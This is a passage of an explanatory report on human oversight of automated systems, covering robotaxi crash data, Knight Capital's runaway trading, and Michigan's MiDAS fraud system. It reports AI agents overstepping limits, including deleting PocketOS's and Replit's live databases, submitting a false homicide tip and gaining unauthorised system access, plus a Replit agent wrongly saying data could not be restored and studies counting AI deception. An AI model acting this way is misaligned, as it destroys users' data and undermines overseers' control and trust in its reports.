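A robotaxi that dents a parked van therefore enters the federal database, while a privately owned Tesla that does the same on FSD does not. Companies also don't have to report crashes they never hear about. Waymo runs its own cars and can check their sensors, but a carmaker may never learn of a crash in a car it sold years ago. The order doesn't require either kind of company to report how many miles its cars drove.

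### The independent study of Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published the best independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve the automation, which left 736.

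Most of these were too minor for a human driver to report. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
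|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind by another car | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The first row shows that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, though the data are consistent with a true reduction anywhere from 60% to 75%. The result for cyclists is almost uninformative, because three crashes are too few to show whether the cars are much safer or much more dangerous around cyclists than human drivers are.

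None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but this is also weak evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

### Waymo's newer figures, and what critics say

In its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure appears to be based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the 58 is right. Waymo also reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

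Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although its method has passed peer review and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is only partly independent, since it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that such descriptions can mislead. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but a language model given only the companies' descriptions identified seven of these. When Jang used the contact records instead, driverless cars were still much less likely than human drivers to be the one that hit the car in front.

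The choice of human benchmark makes a bigger difference, particularly in San Francisco.

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, to the end of 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its taxis spend most of their time, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Both choices are defensible, and the choice between them mainly affects the size of Waymo's advantage. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own rate of 0.67 against the IIHS's human benchmark of 1.27, Waymo has about half the human rate.

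Differences in the roads driven are harder to account for. Analysts object that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more on slow streets than people do, that could explain part of their lower injury rate.

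Another reason driverless crashes cause injury less often than crashes involving human drivers is that about half the driverless Waymos in the study's crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference. It can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating it shows that Waymo improves on how people actually drive, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

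Waymo's results don't apply to other driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but couldn't calculate a rate because they had no mileage data.

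### Why Tesla's figures can't settle the question

Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, according to Fortune (2026). The two groups of miles probably come from different roads, so the more than sixfold difference may overstate how much safer supervised Autopilot is.

Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and five times per million in cities, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on highways but only 30% of their other miles, they will crash 1.4 times per million miles with Autopilot and 3.8 times without it. Autopilot would look nearly three times safer even though it made no difference.

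*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance and a deployed airbag in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, which would mean the crash rate has risen. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year, according to the post, and this shift could be part of the reason.

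Companies can also keep some details of serious crashes secret. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much smaller record. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports 14 crashes in Austin in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek (2026) extrapolated the mileage because Tesla had disclosed it only once. Electrek compared this rate with one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate almost nine times as high.

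The human figure in that comparison seems to count crashes, but a robotaxi's record should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash involving two drivers. National figures on Waymo's site work out to one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle roughly every 300,000 miles. This correction alone reduces "nine times worse" to about five times worse.

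The 14 crashes also probably include some that a human driver would never have reported. If all 14 were serious enough to report, Tesla's rate was about four times the human rate in the IIHS study. If only 22% were, as in the older federal data, the two rates were about equal. Tesla's true rate is probably in between, because the 2025 order has removed many trivial bumps from the database.

Even a reliable rate wouldn't have been much evidence about driverless cars, because these robotaxis had an employee on board to watch them. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* reports that such an employee was on board in all 17 crashes recorded by May 2026.

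Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. It crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these crashes happened on driverless trips, at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver aboard, so the higher speeds, rather than the driver's presence, may explain the injuries.

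### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the decline in attention that sets in when a system nearly always works. It is closely related to the automation bias seen in office and clinical work. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and its owner drives 30 miles a day, the first mistake will come after almost a year, on average, and the owner must then react within a few seconds.

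Better software can lead to more crashes if it makes the driver less attentive. If a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its driver misses 5% of them, there will be five crashes. If an update cuts the mistakes to 20 but the driver relaxes and misses 40%, there will be eight.

The best-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A safety driver was in the car to catch such failures, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers. Uber had previously cut the number of employees in each car from two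 to one.

Tesla's customers do the same task without pay or training. In 2022 NHTSA extended an investigation into whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision. In 16 crashes into emergency and roadwork vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact, leaving the driver almost no time to respond. These still count as Autopilot crashes because the reporting order covers any system that was on during the 30 seconds before a crash.

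Most drivers could have acted sooner without waiting for Autopilot to disengage. NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 54% of them it was at least five seconds. In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures cover only crashes. They show that when supervision failed, the driver had usually not reacted until the last moment. The 82% doesn't measure how often supervision fails, because the 135 crashes exclude drivers who noticed a hazard, such as a stopped fire engine, and braked in time.

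A driver may also wait for a warning that the car never gives. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation, covering about 3.2 million Teslas, into whether FSD fails to detect when glare or fog has degraded its view, and so fails to alert the driver. The agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

### What goes wrong with nobody at the wheel

Some harms from driverless cars hardly appear in crash statistics. Atherton lists several reported incidents involving Waymo robotaxis in 2026:

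- In January, one drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out.
- In March, one obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.
- In April, one entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway.
- Also in April, others drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California.

Blocking an ambulance may do more harm than a dozen minor collisions, but it doesn't count toward the crash rate if nothing touches the car. Human drivers also block ambulances and drive into floods, but nobody has counted how often they do so per mile, so it is impossible to say whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

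Waymo's cars also share software, so they share its faults. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. One update can in principle correct the whole fleet, but only if it works. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025 to stop them passing school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after that update (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

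Driverless car companies employ people who help from a distance. When a Waymo car sends a question, a remote worker looks at its camera images and answers or suggests a route, but the car stays in control. This can free a taxi that has stopped behind a badly parked lorry, but it can't help when a child runs into the road, because the car has to brake before anybody could read the question. It also depends largely on the car detecting that it has a problem, so a robotaxi that mistakes a flooded road for a wet one is unlikely to request help.

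In remote operation, by contrast, a person drives the car over a data link. Tesla's remote staff can do this, and they intervened in five cases in recent crash reports, according to Motorhead. The federal database puts remote assistance and remote operation in the same category, so it can't show whether software or a person was driving.

### Removing the driver, or leaving the driver half in charge

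The fairest test would compare crash rates with and without a safety driver, using the same cars and software on the same streets. Waymo runs cars both with and without safety drivers, and the IIHS study includes 25 reportable crashes from Waymo's supervised driving. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the supervised crash rate.

The IIHS data contains one hint that safety drivers help. Across all companies, the automated car was possibly or probably the main cause of 19 of the 105 reportable crashes with nobody at the wheel, and 4 of the 53 with a safety driver. This would fit if safety drivers prevent some of the software's mistakes but can do little about being hit from behind. However, the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the supervised cars may have been driving on easier roads.

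Another study, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, comes closer to comparing driverless cars with assisted ones. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for recent human-driven cars, many of which have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). However, driver assistance here includes simple features such as emergency braking, and the study doesn't isolate miles people drove with a system like FSD on.

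The evidence therefore supports removing the driver from Waymo's cars on the kinds of city streets where they have driven hundreds of millions of miles. It doesn't support doing so for a system like Autoware, where even an inattentive supervisor would probably prevent some crashes. For systems between these two, an average driver's crash rate doesn't reliably predict how well that person would supervise, because someone who drives well may still stop watching after months without a software mistake.

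## What happens when software acts faster than anyone can stop it?

A driver supervising a car may have several seconds to prevent a crash, but trading software and AI agents can do serious damage in less time than it takes to read a warning. A person watching them can often only reduce the loss. Stock markets have had this problem for decades and mostly rely on automatic limits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

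Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered, which cost the company more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

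Knight used a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old features, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

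In July 2012 Knight wrote a new feature to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. The switch turned on the new feature on seven servers, but on the eighth it turned on Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked.

| New York time | What the software did | What Knight's staff did |
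|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | Began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" | Did not act on any of the 97 emails sent before the market opened |
| 9:30 | Began flooding the market with orders | Saw a large position building up, but could not quickly find its source |
| After 9:30 | Kept sending orders | Searched for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven good servers |
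| About 10:15 | Stopped | Found that Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own |

Removing the new code made things worse, because the seven servers that had been working correctly then started running Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a fault, but Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians had to guess while the software made about 1,500 trades a second. The 212 customer orders set off trades in 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million per order.

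Knight's best chance to prevent the loss came before trading began, when staff received emails that could have warned them of the problem. The emails arrived about every 55 seconds for an hour and a half, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Knight had people watching its positions once the market opened. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits on each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. They were nominally supervising the trading but could not intervene in time.

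Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second. If the software had stopped there and the loss had been proportional to the position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. Instead, it lost about $10 million for each minute its staff spent looking for the fault.

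The company had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Limits and halts instead of a reviewer

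The 2010 rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would break a preset financial limit or looks like a duplicate. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. These controls work even if nobody has recognised the fault.

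US exchanges have a second set of limits, which apply to everyone. For most of the day, shares in large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the limit is 10%. If a share's price stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day, all US share trading usually stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

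These halts give people time to find out what is going on, which makes human judgement possible rather than replacing it. They work because a five-minute delay does most investors little harm, but a car at highway speed has no similarly harmless way to pause.

Price bands might not have saved Knight, though. It helped to move prices by more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks it traded, so many of the others might never have reached a 5% limit. The rule in force at the time, which the bands replaced in 2013, paused a share after a 10% move within five minutes, but only from 9:45, when Knight's software had already been trading for 15 minutes. Exchange limits guard only against extreme prices, so a firm needs a limit on its own orders or positions to prevent huge losses at normal prices.

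### How an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the agent's task as routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent found a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. That volume held the live database.

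PocketOS had not meant to let the agent delete its database. The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also let it delete live storage without confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* explains that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so a single command destroyed both. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was about three months old.

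The deletion took about nine seconds, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours. Rental companies had to reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of joining the online discussion of Crane's post. Recovery was possible only because a copy had survived somewhere the agent's command did not reach. The OECD monitor's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dates from three days after the deletion and lists "significant data loss", so a researcher relying on it would probably overstate the lasting harm.

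When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, a short item in The Verge, advises caution about details from the chatbot. A language model writes such an explanation after the event and can be wrong about why it acted, so Railway's record of the command is better evidence.

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Both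 agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletions but were still technically able to carry them out.

### The false murder tip

An agent's damage can also go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies.

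In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote as someone who might have seen a person "matching the description", but the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

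Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached them, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay, usually reported as two months, "unacceptable". For most of that time, nobody knew about the tip, because Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, according to a White House statement quoted by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They also report that a model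 under test had submitted 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them.

Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal, which fits the known outcomes. But in Philadelphia, that was mostly because the recipient's screening caught the tip, not because of Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic's test had no rule against sending forms, no technical block to enforce one, and no monitoring that would have found the tip the same day. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The White House now requires AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, but it has not said what happens to a company that doesn't.

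### What decides how much damage an agent does

If software repeats a mistake, the damage is roughly its speed multiplied by the time until someone stops it. Suppose an agent sends 20 wrong invoices a minute, and a manager takes ten minutes to notice and five more to stop it. Customers will get 300 wrong invoices. Halving the manager's total response time would reduce that to 150, while limiting the agent to 25 invoices without approval would reduce it to 25.

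A limit of this kind would have saved Knight, whose loss came from millions of small orders, but not PocketOS, which lost everything it had in the storage volume to a single command. The harm from such a command depends on whether the agent has permission to give it and whether anyone can undo it.

| Case | What the software could reach | How fast the harm happened | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
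| Knight Capital | The stock market, with no working limit on its total orders | 45 minutes | Staff eventually stopped the orders |
| PocketOS | The live data and the attached backups | Nine seconds | A copy survived |
| Replit | The live database | Before Lemkin could object | Lemkin could restore an earlier version |
| Philadelphia tip | Forms on public websites | One submission | The tip was in the spam records |

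An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. If the PocketOS agent's token had only allowed changes to web domains, its command would have failed with an error message. However, an agent that can't change the live system also can't repair it in the middle of the night. An organisation can grant wider access for the repair and withdraw it afterwards.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how the service is built. A hosting company can hide deleted data for two days before erasing it, so the customer has time to object to a mistaken deletion that took nine seconds. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions has a similar effect. Trades are harder to undo because someone else has bought or sold the shares. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear the loss on the rest.

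A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an agent deletes a company's database, and a 1 in 100 chance that a separate backup is unusable. The chance of losing everything is then about 1 in 100,000 each year. If the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance is 1 in 1,000, however reliable the backup was.

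### Why the counts of agent incidents differ

Published counts of incidents involving AI agents range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mainly because they cover different things.

The AI evaluation organisation METR has documented 44 cases. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), by METR's president, discusses patterns in such incidents across the industry. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which business AI systems caused damage without an attacker's involvement. The often-quoted figure of 698 comes from *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers searched more than 180,000 transcripts posted online, looking for signs that an AI system was deceiving its user or acting against their wishes.

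*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports, mostly user complaints on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified that the events in them took place. According to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), the news site Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

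| Count | Collected by | Does a case require damage? |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | Cyera | Yes |
| 698 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | No, deceiving the user is enough |
| 3,607 | Reward Hacking in the Wild | No, 41% involved no real damage |
| Tens of thousands | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |

Counting only serious harm removes much of the difference. Of the 3,607 user reports, 622 involve a destructive action. The language model rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, which is closer to Cyera's 188 than to the headline figure. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) treats the companies' investigations as alarming but acknowledges that most of the episodes are not known to have hurt anyone.

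These public collections, like the broader incident databases, are not random samples. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a reason to look hard for cases, though that doesn't make the cases false. The PocketOS case could appear in several of these collections, so adding up their totals could count it more than once.

### What the incidents could be divided by

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives one of the few counts that come with a denominator. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The company first searched the transcripts of exercises where this seemed possible, then searched a much larger collection, including many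 tests unrelated to hacking.

| Transcripts | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, where internet access seemed possible | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, flagged for a closer look | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Wider search, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although Claude's behaviour was the same. Most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so there was no opportunity for this kind of harm. The first rate is the most informative of the three, but the first search missed some exercises that had internet access. The first rate also doesn't apply to ordinary office work, because Claude's task in these exercises was to break into computers, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

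Violations can also be measured as a share of a model's responses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But an agent may need hundreds of responses to finish a single task. If a task takes 200 responses and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of such a violation, almost 2% of tasks will include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and violations may cluster in a few tasks.

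Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour produce much higher figures. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of coding tests in which testers wrote the beginning of its response. Mythos Preview did so in 18% to 25%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by the number of real coding tasks would greatly overestimate the number of deletions.

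How often people let agents run without approving each step also matters. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

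As they gain experience, many users seem to stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when needed. This may be a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly writing the wrong program, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

The same study looked at actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that 73% of the actions had some kind of human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and could easily have mistaken a harmless test for a live system or the reverse. At a rate of 0.8%, a service whose agents take a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones.

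These figures cover the use of one company's agents, and models have improved since early 2026. They also don't show how often sessions with and without step-by-step approval ended in damage. Companies that sell coding agents could estimate this if their logs record both the approval setting and the commands the agent ran.

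## Do unreviewed decisions cause more harm than reviewed ones?

Unreviewed decisions sometimes cause more harm than reviewed ones. In Michigan, a state review overturned 85% of the fraud findings that a computer had made alone, but only 44% of those that had gone to an investigator. But in experiments with software that is more accurate than people, letting a person overrule it usually makes the decisions worse. Hardly any studies have measured how often reviewers prevent rare disasters, although many people want reviewers for that reason.

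### Which arrangements to compare

A decision can come from a machine alone, from a person alone, or from a person who has seen the machine's output. Suppose each arrangement handles the same 1,000 cases:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 60 |
| Person alone | 120 |
| Person with machine | 80 |

An agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the errors the software makes alone with the errors that remain when people review its decisions. Here, the reviewers add 20 errors. The company selling the software can truthfully say that it makes half as many errors as a person, and a researcher can say that it reduces people's errors by a third, but neither comparison shows whether the reviewers improve on the software alone.

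Most published claims don't compare unreviewed decisions with reviewed ones. Waymo's crash figures compare driverless cars with human drivers, and academic experiments usually compare people with and without AI help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

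*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, treats whether software is better than a judge and whether it improves a judge's decisions as separate questions. The review finds that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Software that predicts well may therefore do little good or harm if judges mostly ignore it.

The reviewed and unreviewed cases also have to be comparable, which they aren't if staff get the hardest ones. Michigan used both arrangements at the same time, but for different kinds of cases.

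### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, on 1 October 2013. One of its contractors had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The ruling describes how the system worked:

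1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer didn't say in which weeks the person had earned the money, the software spread it evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged income in Australia.
2. If someone seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.
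3. If the person didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found them guilty of intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose the answer "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
5. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could collect the money from their tax refunds and wages.

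Fraud requires intent under Michigan law, and MiDAS had no way of telling whether anyone had meant to deceive the agency.

Many people probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming benefits long ago, often at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, did not respond to hers. MiDAS charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty.

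*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that MiDAS also lacked documents the agency already had, because it couldn't read faxes that staff had scanned into another system. Judges hearing appeals were blaming MiDAS for false accusations by April 2014, but the agency let it keep deciding fraud cases until August 2015.

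George Patterson, a millwright, had recorded every payment and confirmation number in a ledger when the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $18,000. He paid a lawyer $2,000 that he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him. Kruth reports in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* that the agency then accused him again over the same period, and that it made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average.

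A caseworker would have had time to check these accusations. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, a federal appeals court noted that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current benefits. The state took their money, or refused them new benefits, months or years after the finding.

### Was the error rate 93%, 85% or 70%?

All three figures come from the state's own re-examination of the findings, but they cover different groups of cases. Bridge Michigan reports that by December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 findings and confirmed 1,462 as fraud. The widely cited 93% is the share of reviewed findings that the agency did not confirm as fraud.

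Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gives the final results, which cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
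| Total | 62,784 | About 44,100 | 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases all belonged to the computer-only group, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other 17,768 to bring the average down to 85%. The 93% figure is therefore accurate for the first batch but too high for the whole system.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They still owed money, but without the fraud penalty, a debt like Cahoo's would have been $7,095 instead of $35,475.

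The agency refunded about $20.8 million after the review. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024. By then, some of the people MiDAS had accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Would investigators have prevented the wrong findings?

If the agency had reversed 44% of the computer's findings instead of 85%, it would have overturned about 17,700 of them, about 16,500 fewer than it did. Because the two groups of cases were different, this difference can't be treated as the number of wrong findings that investigators would have prevented.

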